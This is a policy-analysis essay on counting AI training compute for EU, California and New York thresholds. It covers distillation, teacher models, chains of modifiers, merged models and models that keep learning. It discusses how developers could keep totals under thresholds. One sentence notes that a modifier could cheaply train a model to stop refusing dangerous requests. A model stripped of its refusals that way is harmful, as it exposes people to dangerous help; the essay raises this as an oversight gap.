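Substituting the second line into the first makes V3's total equal to itself plus the compute that both models used, which is impossible. A workable rule has to add up activities instead of models. The developer would list every run that fed into V3, directly or through R1, and count each one once. The figure in the middle row of the table uses this method.

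Such a list would still have gaps. The V3 report, from December 2024, describes V3's teacher as "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model". The R1 that DeepSeek released the following month had already learned from V3, so V3's teacher was presumably an earlier version, and the 147,000 hours may not cover it. DeepSeek also trained specialist models for fields such as mathematics and programming, which wrote examples for V3. If the 5,000 post-training hours cover only V3 itself, these specialists are missing too. Both reports also leave out earlier research. V3's reported cost excludes preliminary experiments, and R1's table covers only H800 chips, although DeepSeek first tried its methods on a smaller model using A100s. Casper and colleagues may be right about large amounts of hidden compute if these experiments were extensive, but only DeepSeek's logs could show whether they were.

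R1's development also shows a weakness in any rule that excludes a teacher's training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that a late stage of R1's training "starts anew" from V3-Base. DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on worked examples that its earlier reinforcement learning had produced. The released R1 therefore contains none of R1-Zero's parameter updates, which took 101,000 of the 147,000 hours. In effect R1-Zero was one of R1's teachers, so such a rule could exclude its training compute even though DeepSeek trained both models for the same project.

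A developer could use the same method to lower its total. Suppose it uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a base model and 3 × 10^24 to improve it with reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. It then has the improved model (the teacher) write examples and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model (the student) on them, using another 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the teacher's reinforcement learning isn't counted, the student's total is 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, and the student may be nearly as capable as the teacher.

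The Commission's general principle, which covers all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, suggests that the reinforcement learning should count, but its guidance specifically excludes compute used to train teacher models. A sentence saying that the exclusion doesn't apply when teacher and student start from the same base would resolve the conflict. Changing the rule for this case would be better than changing it for all distillation, because here the teacher's extra training is just a stage of the student's own development.

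### Teachers behind a paid interface

When the teacher model belongs to another company, the student's developer usually sends it prompts through a paid interface and gets text back. The developer knows how many tokens it bought but not the teacher's size or training compute. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer can't measure compute on hardware it has no access to, which limits what a law can sensibly require it to count.

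How much this matters depends on which option the regulator has chosen. Suppose a developer buys 50 billion tokens from a model that might have anywhere from 30 billion to 600 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the text took between 3 × 10^21 and 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Even the upper figure, twenty times the lower, is only 0.6 percent of the EU threshold, so a rough estimate is enough unless the student model is already very close to the threshold.

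Under full counting, if the teacher's training took between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, any student would exceed the EU threshold. Whether it also exceeded the American one could depend entirely on the teacher's exact training compute, which is a competitor's secret that the student's developer couldn't discover by keeping better records.

Casper and colleagues would let the developer estimate compute from market prices, but the price of a token has to cover the teacher's training, the supplier's staff and its profit as well as inference. At $10 per million tokens, the 50 billion tokens would cost $500,000. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, that would buy 7 × 10^23 FLOP, at least twelve times the estimate from the token count. Some of the difference is effectively a share of the teacher's training, so a rule meant to count only inference can unintentionally count part of that training if developers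 estimate from price. A regulator that wants to count only inference should ask for an estimate based on tokens, or require suppliers to state a typical number of operations per token. Suppliers may object to stating that number, since it would reveal roughly how large their models are.

Some developers have reason not to report such use. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and OpenAI's terms restrict using their outputs to build competitors. A developer that broke such terms would be unlikely to list the outputs in an itemised report. The outputs wouldn't show up in its chip logs either, because the teacher ran on somebody else's chips. The supplier's records of each customer's purchases would be better evidence.

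A model can also learn from a rival by accident. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic data in V3-Base's pre-training, but the *DeepSeek-R1* paper acknowledges that some of the web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Nobody can reliably count those tokens. The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data covers them, as does the exemption Casper and colleagues propose for free, open resources. Both exemptions are practical here, although they mean that the same answer counts if a developer buys it but not if the developer finds it on a website.

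### Openly released models

The compute used to make open models is often known. Casper and colleagues would still not count it, because records of how open resources were made are often inconsistent and those resources set a minimum capability for everyone.

The first reason is weak when the original developer has published its compute, as DeepSeek has for V3-Base. The second is better, since a law gains little by regulating another copy of a model that everyone can download. But it doesn't cover a student model that learns from the downloaded model and then surpasses it. The student exceeds the freely available baseline, and its capability comes from both the compute used to train the original and the compute used to train the student.

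R1's 32-billion-parameter student shows how much the treatment of open models can change a count. Under the Commission's rules, its total is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all from training the Qwen model it started from. Casper and colleagues would exempt Qwen's compute because another company released the weights for free, but they would count R1's because DeepSeek made that teacher itself, which gives about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The two totals are almost the same but include almost entirely different operations. If an outside developer distilled the released R1 into the same Qwen model, its total under the exemption would be about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek's.

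Casper and colleagues would still count the compute used for models the developer itself released in about the six months before it began developing the new one. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners can't avoid counting a model's compute by releasing it openly for each other to use. Companies that cooperate without an agreement would be harder to catch.

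Any such cut-off produces a sudden jump. Suppose DeepSeek had started another model from V3-Base and given it as much further training as R1. If it had started five months after releasing the base, the total would have been 2.93 million chip-hours. Starting at seven months would have reduced the total to 147,000, a twentieth as much, for an identical model. Nothing about AI development favors six months over five or nine. A shorter window is easier to wait out, and a longer one keeps counting compute that competitors have been free to use for some time.

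A project's start date isn't always clear either. DeepSeek tested R1's methods on a smaller model before scaling up, and a developer in its position could date its project from the first test or from the main run. With a strict time window, a difference of a few weeks could decide whether the base model's compute counts.

Tapering the count would make the jump smaller. If the counted share of an earlier release fell by a twelfth each month, a month's delay would remove about 232,000 hours from the V3-Base example instead of 2.78 million. The twelve-month period would still be arbitrary, but the choice would matter less. A regulator could also count a developer's own releases regardless of age. The developer has the records, so the practical reason for exempting older releases doesn't apply. However, companies that publish their models would then have higher totals than competitors that download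 them.

### New York's deleted clause

New York's original law covered distilled models without counting the teacher model's compute. It applied to models that passed its compute and cost thresholds, and to models made from one of those by "knowledge distillation". The National Law Review described this as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The distillation had to cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog.

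Such a clause applies based on whether the teacher is a frontier model, not on how many operations went into it, which avoids double counting and circular totals. It also suits teachers behind a paid interface, since a buyer can more easily find out whether a model is a frontier model than how much compute it used.

The $5 million minimum limited which models the clause could cover. At Heim and Koessler's price, it corresponds to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a fourteenth of the main threshold, so the clause would have covered some students well below 10^26 FLOP. At DeepSeek's price of $2 per chip-hour, $5 million would pay for 2.5 million chip-hours, almost as many as V3's pre-training used. Creating R1's fine-tuning data cost about $10,000. A developer could have distilled a frontier model the way R1's students were made, by fine-tuning an existing model on a modest set of examples, for far less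 than the minimum.

The March 2026 amendment replaced the clause and the $100 million condition with California's definition, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. That definition counts later modifications to "a preceding foundation model", but a student trained on a teacher's text isn't a modified version of the teacher, so it doesn't clearly include the teacher's compute. The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* doesn't mention distillation either.

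The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) criticises compute-based definitions partly because distilled models inherit much of a larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Under New York's amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, a company could distil a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations into one trained with 9 × 10^25. The distilled model would not be a frontier model unless the state's regulator or a court interpreted the definition to include the original model's compute.

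## When is a changed or combined model a new model, and who developed it?

A compute total applies to a particular model, and the duties that follow from it fall on a particular company. The model and the company are easy to identify when one company trains a single model and releases it unchanged, but harder to identify when another company trains the model further, when a developer combines several models, or when training continues after release.

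### Europe's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the same provider later does to the model, before or after release, is part of the same model's development. A provider can't reset its compute total by giving an update a new name. For example, if the provider of Apertus, the open Swiss model, is also behind Apertus 1.5, the compute for 1.5's continued pre-training adds to the original total.

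Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than one third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change. For an original model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

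Training a whole model on one more token takes a modifier about as much compute as it took the original developer, so using a third of the original compute usually means training on a third as much data. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would need another 5 trillion. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach this level and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

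A modifier above the one-third compute threshold normally has to document only its own changes and its new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on all the duties for such models. Compute used to generate private synthetic data counts toward the threshold only if the original has systemic risk, because the guidelines count compute more narrowly for other models.

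The Commission made the line relative so that it would treat large and small models alike, since training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. But the line still treats models differently depending on how much data they were originally trained on. Take two models with 8 billion parameters, one trained on 2 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion. Training either on another trillion tokens uses 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 50 percent of the first model's original compute and 7 percent of the second's. Only whoever modifies the first model becomes a provider. That could be right if extra data changes a model more when it was trained on less, but the Commission doesn't make that argument.

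Companies often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can't know or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines set a fallback threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it doesn't. The fallback is usually much stricter than a third of the original's actual compute. For an original without systemic risk that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a true third would be 3 × 10^24, ninety times the fallback. A company fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model would reach that fallback after about 80 billion tokens, so it has good reason to attempt even a rough estimate of the original's compute. The fallback is more lenient only when the original took less compute than the 10^25 or 10^23 FLOP figure used to calculate it. This can happen with a model below 10^25 that the Commission has designated as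 having systemic risk, or an unusually capable model below 10^23 that still qualifies as general-purpose.

### Three modifiers in a row

Suppose three unconnected companies train the same model in turn. Each adds 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and releases the result for the next to work on.

| Stage | Compute added (FLOP) | Share of first model | Share of model received | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
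| First model | 6 × 10^24 | – | – | 6 × 10^24 |
| Company A | 1.8 × 10^24 | 30% | 30% | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Company B | 1.8 × 10^24 | 30% | 23% | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Company C | 1.8 × 10^24 | 30% | 19% | 1.14 × 10^25 |

None of the three crosses the one-third threshold, but together they add 90 percent of the first model's compute. The guidelines don't say whether such additions accumulate, or which model is the "original" for companies B and C. If the original is the model each company received, the threshold rises at every step. Companies that each stayed just under a third could then add 137 percent of the first model's compute in three steps, and after eight steps the model would have almost ten times the compute it started with.

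A single company that makes several small changes raises a similar question. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify whether one modifier's changes over time add up toward the one-third threshold. It also notes that the guidelines emphasize cumulative compute and responsibility over a model's life cycle, which is a good reason to add the changes together. That reasoning is weaker for a chain of separate companies, because no single company controls the whole life cycle.

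Company C's model is also over the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, but only a provider has to notify the Commission, and none of the companies that modified the model counts as a provider under the one-third indicator. The first company isn't responsible for what others did to its model. The Commission could still treat company C as the provider, because the indicator isn't conclusive and the underlying test includes changes in systemic risk. It would have to decide whether going from 9.6 × 10^24 to 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP is a significant change or a small increase that happens to cross the threshold.

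One remedy would be to count all the compute added since the last model that had a provider. Company B would then become a provider, because A and B together added 60 percent. But the count would restart from B's model, so company C, which added 19 percent, would still not be a provider. Making anyone who takes a model past 10^25 FLOP its provider would close that gap, but it could impose the full duties on a small firm that added the last 0.1 percent. Either remedy also depends on records that company A has no duty to keep, so the facts needed to apply it could be missing.

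Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly to avoid measuring a model again after every round of fine-tuning. But under that rule, if the three companies in the example had only fine-tuned the model, its official total would remain 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

It can also be unclear who modified a model. Many AI companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, where the customer uploads examples and the company runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a later Commission FAQ also links responsibility to the level of modification and to operational control. When the customer chooses the data and the company holds the weights, each controls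 part of the process, and even complete logs wouldn't settle which of them modified the model.

### Later changes under American law

California's SB 53 has no one-third rule and instead counts toward a model's training compute any later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". For a company that keeps training its own model, this works much like Europe's life-cycle rule. The text is less clear about outside modifiers. The definition of a frontier model counts all the compute that went into the model, but the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used". On the most natural reading, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. A chain of modifiers could then produce a model above the threshold without any of them becoming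 a frontier developer.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the Governor vetoed in September 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model would itself have been covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. If the fine-tuning used less compute, the result would have been a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing severe harm. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible for a chain of small modifications, even if it had no control over them.

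The table shows how the three approaches apply to modifications by an outside company, assuming that the company knows the original model's compute and that the cost conditions in SB 1047 are met.

| Original model (operations) | Modification (operations) | EU one-third rule | SB 53, natural reading | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Covered (67%) | Not covered | Not covered |
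| 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | Not covered (20%) | Not covered | Covered |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Not covered (24%) | Covered | Covered |

Under the EU rule, the larger the original model, the more compute a modifier can use without becoming a provider. In the last row, the modifier uses twelve times the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk and still isn't a provider by the one-third indicator.

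Under SB 53's second test for changed models, a frontier developer must publish a new report when it deploys "a substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The California Legislature largely left companies to decide what this phrase means. Each large developer must explain in its published safety plan how it decides when a change is substantial. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have the same duty to report but don't have to publish a criterion. Two companies could therefore make the same update and only one of them report it, although outsiders can compare the large developers' criteria.

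### Merged, mixed and ensembled models

Developers can also build a model from several finished ones. In merging, they combine the models' parameters into a single set, for example by averaging them. In a mixture built from existing models, parts of each model become separate experts, and developers train a small network called a router to select which experts process each token. An ensemble keeps the models separate and either sends each question to the most suitable model or chooses the best of several answers.

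In the JRC study, Erben and colleagues propose different ways to count compute for merged models, mixtures and ensembles. For a merged model, they add up the compute of the original models but count any shared training only once. For a mixture, they would normally count only the compute of the largest model. They don't add up the compute of the models in an ensemble, because combining the models' answers doesn't change any parameters.

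The choice can change the total tenfold. The table compares ten unrelated models of 10^25 FLOP each with ten branches of one base model, where the base took 7 × 10^24 FLOP and each branch added 10^24 FLOP. Neither case includes training after the models are combined.

| Counting rule | Ten unrelated models (FLOP) | Ten branches of one base (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model only | 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 |
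| Sum, with shared training counted once | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Sum of each model's full total | 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 |

By default, Erben and colleagues count only the largest model's compute for a mixture, because they think a mixture, like an ensemble, mostly draws on abilities its components already have, and because they consider this rule more practical. They admit that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. For example, one model of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and nine of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, although training all ten took 9.05 × 10^25 FLOP. They know of no evidence that developers do this widely or that doing so uses compute efficiently, and they suggest that regulators reconsider the rule if such evidence appears.

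The default for mixtures is hard to reconcile with their rule for merging. They add up the compute of merged models, though they acknowledge that the sum overstates the merged model's capability because merging brings diminishing returns. Ten unrelated models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would therefore count as 10^26 FLOP if averaged into one model, but as 10^25 if kept as ten experts, even though the mixture preserves more of what each model learned. They also add up the compute when a developer fuses separately trained models for text, images and sound.

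The Commission is more consistent because it includes the compute behind all the combined weights, whether the developer averages them or uses them as a starting point for further training. This may overstate what the combined model can do, but a provider can contest the resulting presumption with test results. California's law has no such procedure, so the choice of rule would matter more there. The law refers to "a preceding foundation model" in the singular and doesn't specify how to treat several.

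Erben and colleagues argue that an ensemble typically has no capabilities beyond those of its members, so it is unlikely to have high-impact capabilities if none of them does. They also note that an ensemble can perform better than any single member. The legal result depends on the definition of "model", which in both California and New York covers a "machine-based system". Ten models of 1.1 × 10^25 operations each behind one chat window might fit that definition as a single model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

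### Models that keep changing

Compute thresholds are easiest to apply when training has a clear end. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as training a model, freezing its parameters, evaluating it and deploying it. Freezing gives the regulator a fixed model and a final compute total, which are not available if the model keeps learning.

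If a provider releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then adds 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP of training a month, the model passes the EU threshold in the seventh month. Recital 111 counts activities "prior to deployment", which could exclude everything after the first release, but the Commission tells providers to monitor compute throughout the life cycle. The two texts are compatible if each update counts as training before the deployment of the updated version.

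Another difficulty is deciding when the provider must notify the Commission. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty to notify could arise when a provider commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. The provider in the example would notify the Commission at the start if that period were twelve months, and about a month later if it were six.

A model can also learn separately on each user's device. If a copy of an 8-billion-parameter model trains on a million tokens of its user's text, it uses 4.8 × 10^16 FLOP. A million copies would together use 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, but each copy's total would barely change. If the provider merged all the updates into one model, the full amount would count toward that model's total. By contrast, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as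 New Models* that when a chatbot only remembers facts about its user, the memory changes the model's input and not the model.

Under the Commission's life-cycle rule, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 appear to be one model, because the same company built both on V3-Base. The guidelines don't say whether the compute total for such a model includes every branch. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and makes eight variants, using another 2 × 10^23 for each. Counting the base model's training, each variant took 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but the whole family took 1.06 × 10^25.

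Counting each variant's own training compute plus the base model's measures capability better than adding up all the variants, because a coding variant gains nothing from the training of a medical one. If 10,000 customers each used 10^20 FLOP to fine-tune their own version, adding up all the versions would raise the model's total by 10^24 FLOP, though no version would be much more capable.

According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the Commission's April 2025 draft distinguished "new distinct models", which each needed their own documentation, from "new versions", which only required a provider to update existing documents. The final guidelines use a single life cycle for everything a provider builds on one pre-training run. That avoids disputes about when a version becomes a new model, but an itemised report still has to identify the version it describes. Product labels aren't always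 enough for that. tairc's *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* points out that Anthropic's dated model names refer to fixed versions, while Google can move a "latest" label to a newer release.

### Models with several developers

In Europe, splitting the work between companies doesn't lower a model's total compute, because the threshold applies to the model. The Commission treats a company as the provider if it has another company develop a model and then releases that model under its own name. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. Apertus, for example, came from such a collaboration between two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The Commission could require partners to name a responsible entity before training starts.

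California's wording leaves a larger gap. If two companies each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to one model, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model. But neither company has itself used more than 10^26, which the definition of a frontier developer seems to require. The California Legislature counted affiliates' revenue when it defined large developers, but it didn't mention their compute. Read literally, the law would let a corporate group divide a training run between two subsidiaries so that neither was a frontier developer. A court might reject that reading because it would allow obvious evasion. Casper and colleagues' proposal to treat formal partners as one developer would remove the doubt if it also covered affiliates. Rules aimed at companies instead of models might also remove it.

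### Judging newness by behaviour

Compute is an indirect sign that a model has changed. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a hypothetical mental health assistant that starts giving dubious advice after a routine update to its underlying model. In a companion to the JRC study on compute, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring such changes in behaviour directly. They say there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, so a regulator would have to choose how much change makes a model new.

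Their preferred method compares the two models' capability profiles. The tests come from *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, which scores a model in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The regulator takes the change in each area, ignores whether it is a gain or a loss, and adds up the four results:

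distance = |change 1| + |change 2| + |change 3| + |change 4|

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single change because successive changes in the same direction add up. Suppose the regulator sets the limit at 0.5, and companies A, B and C in turn each raise a model's reasoning score by 0.2. Each change is below the limit, but the last version is 0.6 away from the first and counts as new. The regulator still has to specify the first model as the baseline, but if that model is openly available, company C can test both versions itself without compute records from A or B.

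The other method compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called CAPA, for chance adjusted probability agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. On questions with four options, two such models that are each right 80 percent of the time would agree on about 65 percent. If they actually agree on 90 percent, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the models agree no more often than unrelated ones would. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

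The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported in 2023 that researchers had asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime. In March it was right 97.6 percent of the time, and in June, under the same name, 2.4 percent. With those figures CAPA is close to zero, as it would be for two unrelated models. But because every number was prime, a model would score 100 percent by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". GPT-4 may have switched from mostly answering "yes" to mostly answering "no" without losing any mathematical ability, and a profile based on a wide range of tasks might hardly have changed.

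Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the EU defines general-purpose models by the breadth of what they can do. But a profile can miss narrow changes that matter for safety. For example, a modifier could train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests while leaving its abilities almost unchanged. That takes little compute, so the one-third rule would miss it too. The researchers suggest adding what a model tends to do (its propensities) to the profile, but leave that for future work.

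Testing every altered model would be expensive, and it can't be done before the altered model exists. The study therefore considers cheaper indicators, such as the compute, money or data used for a change. These need different limits for different techniques, because quantisation, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision, can change the model's behaviour without any training, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one.

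Pacchiardi and colleagues propose finding usable limits by applying one technique at several strengths to a set of models, measuring how far each profile moves, and checking whether the indicator predicts the movement. They suggest that regulators concentrate on popular techniques, such as fine-tuning, distillation and quantisation. They describe, as an example, an experiment that would quantise several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits. They ran no experiments and set no limits, so there are no results yet showing that the test works in practice.

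The Commission's one-third figure has the same weakness. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, but its guidelines cite no experiment. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 percent after fine-tuning that used about 2 percent of its original compute. A gain on one narrow test doesn't prove that a third is too high for general capabilities. A regulator could test this by training several models further with 2, 10 and 33 percent of their original compute and comparing their profiles before and after.

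## What would an exact count still miss?

Even if every developer counted its training compute perfectly, under one agreed set of rules, some models would still be on the wrong side of the threshold, because compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability is only a proxy for risk. The link between compute and capability is well documented for one measure, a model's error in predicting text after pre-training. The link is looser for particular skills, and it shifts as training methods improve.

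### How closely capability follows compute

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a scaling law to the results:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ training tokens^0.28

The 1.69 is the error that remains however large the model, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. With ten times as much compute, a developer can use about 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens, which cuts the parameter term by 32 percent and the data term by 28 percent. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, that lowers the loss from about 1.94 to 1.86. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 and got different constants but a similar result.

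A developer can use such a formula to forecast the loss of its next model quite accurately. It is less useful to a regulator, because its constants describe one company's methods and data, while a threshold applies to every company.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) used Epoch AI's historical data to compare how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. Models trained with more compute generally predicted better, and added compute explained more of the improvement over the period than better algorithms did. But methods also improved, so a given amount of compute produced a much better model at the end of the period than at the start.

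Performance on a single task is harder to predict from compute than loss is. OpenAI trained several sizes of GPT-3 on the same amount of text. The 13-billion-parameter version got fewer than 10 percent of three-digit additions right, while the 175-billion-parameter version, which used about 13 times as much compute, got about 80 percent right. A compute threshold between the two would have separated them well for this skill, but they performed much alike on easier tasks.

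Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps often come from the way researchers score a task. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 45 percent of the time, it gets the whole answer right about 9 percent of the time. At 93 percent per digit, that rises to about 80 percent. The score can therefore jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily. This still matters to a regulator because many dangerous tasks also consist of a chain of steps that must all succeed, so steady improvement at each step could produce a sudden change in what a model can accomplish.

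Reinforcement learning weakens the link further. The founding work on scaling laws measured loss, which Jared Kaplan, who led some of that work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers an excellent research tool. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Adding reinforcement learning compute to the total, as the AI laws do, makes the total more complete, but it doesn't show that an operation used for reinforcement learning adds as much capability as one used for pre-training.

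Erben and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened because of synthetic data, self-play and reasoning at the time of use. They still consider compute the best proxy available before a model is deployed.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep getting the same capability from less compute, through better architectures, cleaner data and more efficient training. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The table projects that trend forward for a capability that takes exactly 10^26 FLOP today.

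| Time from now | Halving every 5 months (FLOP) | Every 8 months (FLOP) | Every 14 months (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 3 years | 6.8 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |

At the central rate, in about 27 months a model that is just over the American threshold today would need only a tenth as much compute, which is about the EU's threshold. This reduction would take almost four years at the slow end of the interval and about 17 months at the fast end.

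Two models allow a rough check of the eight-month halving time. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scored 88.5 percent with about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training. It used about a sixth of the compute 21 months later, which matches that halving time.

The close match is partly luck. V3 is far better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics, so the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level had probably fallen by more than a factor of six. But V3 also learned from R1 and from web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models, so other models' compute contributed to its score. Whatever the exact rate, V3 is stronger than GPT-4 but falls below the EU's 10^25 threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds.

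More recent work suggests that a single halving time is too simple. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested individual improvements and found that much of the efficiency gain depends on scale. The largest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute. The paper could account for an efficiency gain of about 6,930 times between 2012 and 2023, equivalent to halving the required compute about every ten months, but only for models trained at the frontier, and small models gained far less.

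If that pattern holds, the table overstates how quickly small developers could reproduce today's frontier models on small budgets. The pattern is less reassuring about large developers, which would benefit most from further improvements. Both studies measured pre-training using data up to 2023, so neither covers the period when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

### Frontier models below the American threshold

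By late 2026 this problem affected the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less compute than that to train, some considerably less. Some of the models below the threshold advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects that progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research.

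The disclosure is unusual, because the leading laboratories generally keep these figures secret. It is also hard to check or use, because McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and didn't explain which activities Anthropic counted. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) reports that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes post-training, but this doesn't settle whether it includes synthetic data, discarded runs or the training of teacher models. In the invented project used earlier to compare accounting schemes, the broadest total was more than four and a half times the narrowest. A Claude model with a similar history and a total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP under the narrowest scheme would have a total of 2.3 × 10^26 under the broadest.

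"Most" also leaves room for exceptions. Another commenter in the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, thinks Anthropic's strongest models, in its Mythos and Fable lines, probably took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Nesov also considers a case in which Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods have since made training three times as efficient. A new model of the same strength would then take 10^26 FLOP, which is not enough to exceed the threshold. Both inputs are an outsider's guesses, but the example shows how little further progress would be needed for such a model to fall outside the rule.

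The legal effect differs between the EU and California. A Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP is well above the EU threshold, so it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. In California it isn't a frontier model, so SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to publish a report when it releases the model. Anthropic would still need a general safety plan if any other model it had trained exceeded 10^26 FLOP, because that duty falls on the developer.

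McCandlish's statement doesn't show that the same is true of other companies. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but it can't see their figures. It has also taken a position in the debate, supporting a lower threshold since June 2026. McCandlish says a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, which makes the disclosure harder to dismiss as lobbying for an advantage.

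### Computation after training ends

Running a finished model doesn't add to its training total, but using more compute at this stage can let the model achieve much more. A developer or user can let the model reason longer before it answers, have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt, or split the work among many copies.

OpenAI measured the effect of repeated attempts when it introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. On a difficult American mathematics contest, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93 percent when a scoring program chose among 1,000. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested o3, the next model in the series, on visual puzzles. o3 scored 75.7 percent at a lower compute setting and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much compute, which roughly halved the failures.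 The improvement was small relative to the extra compute, but the training total was the same in both tests.

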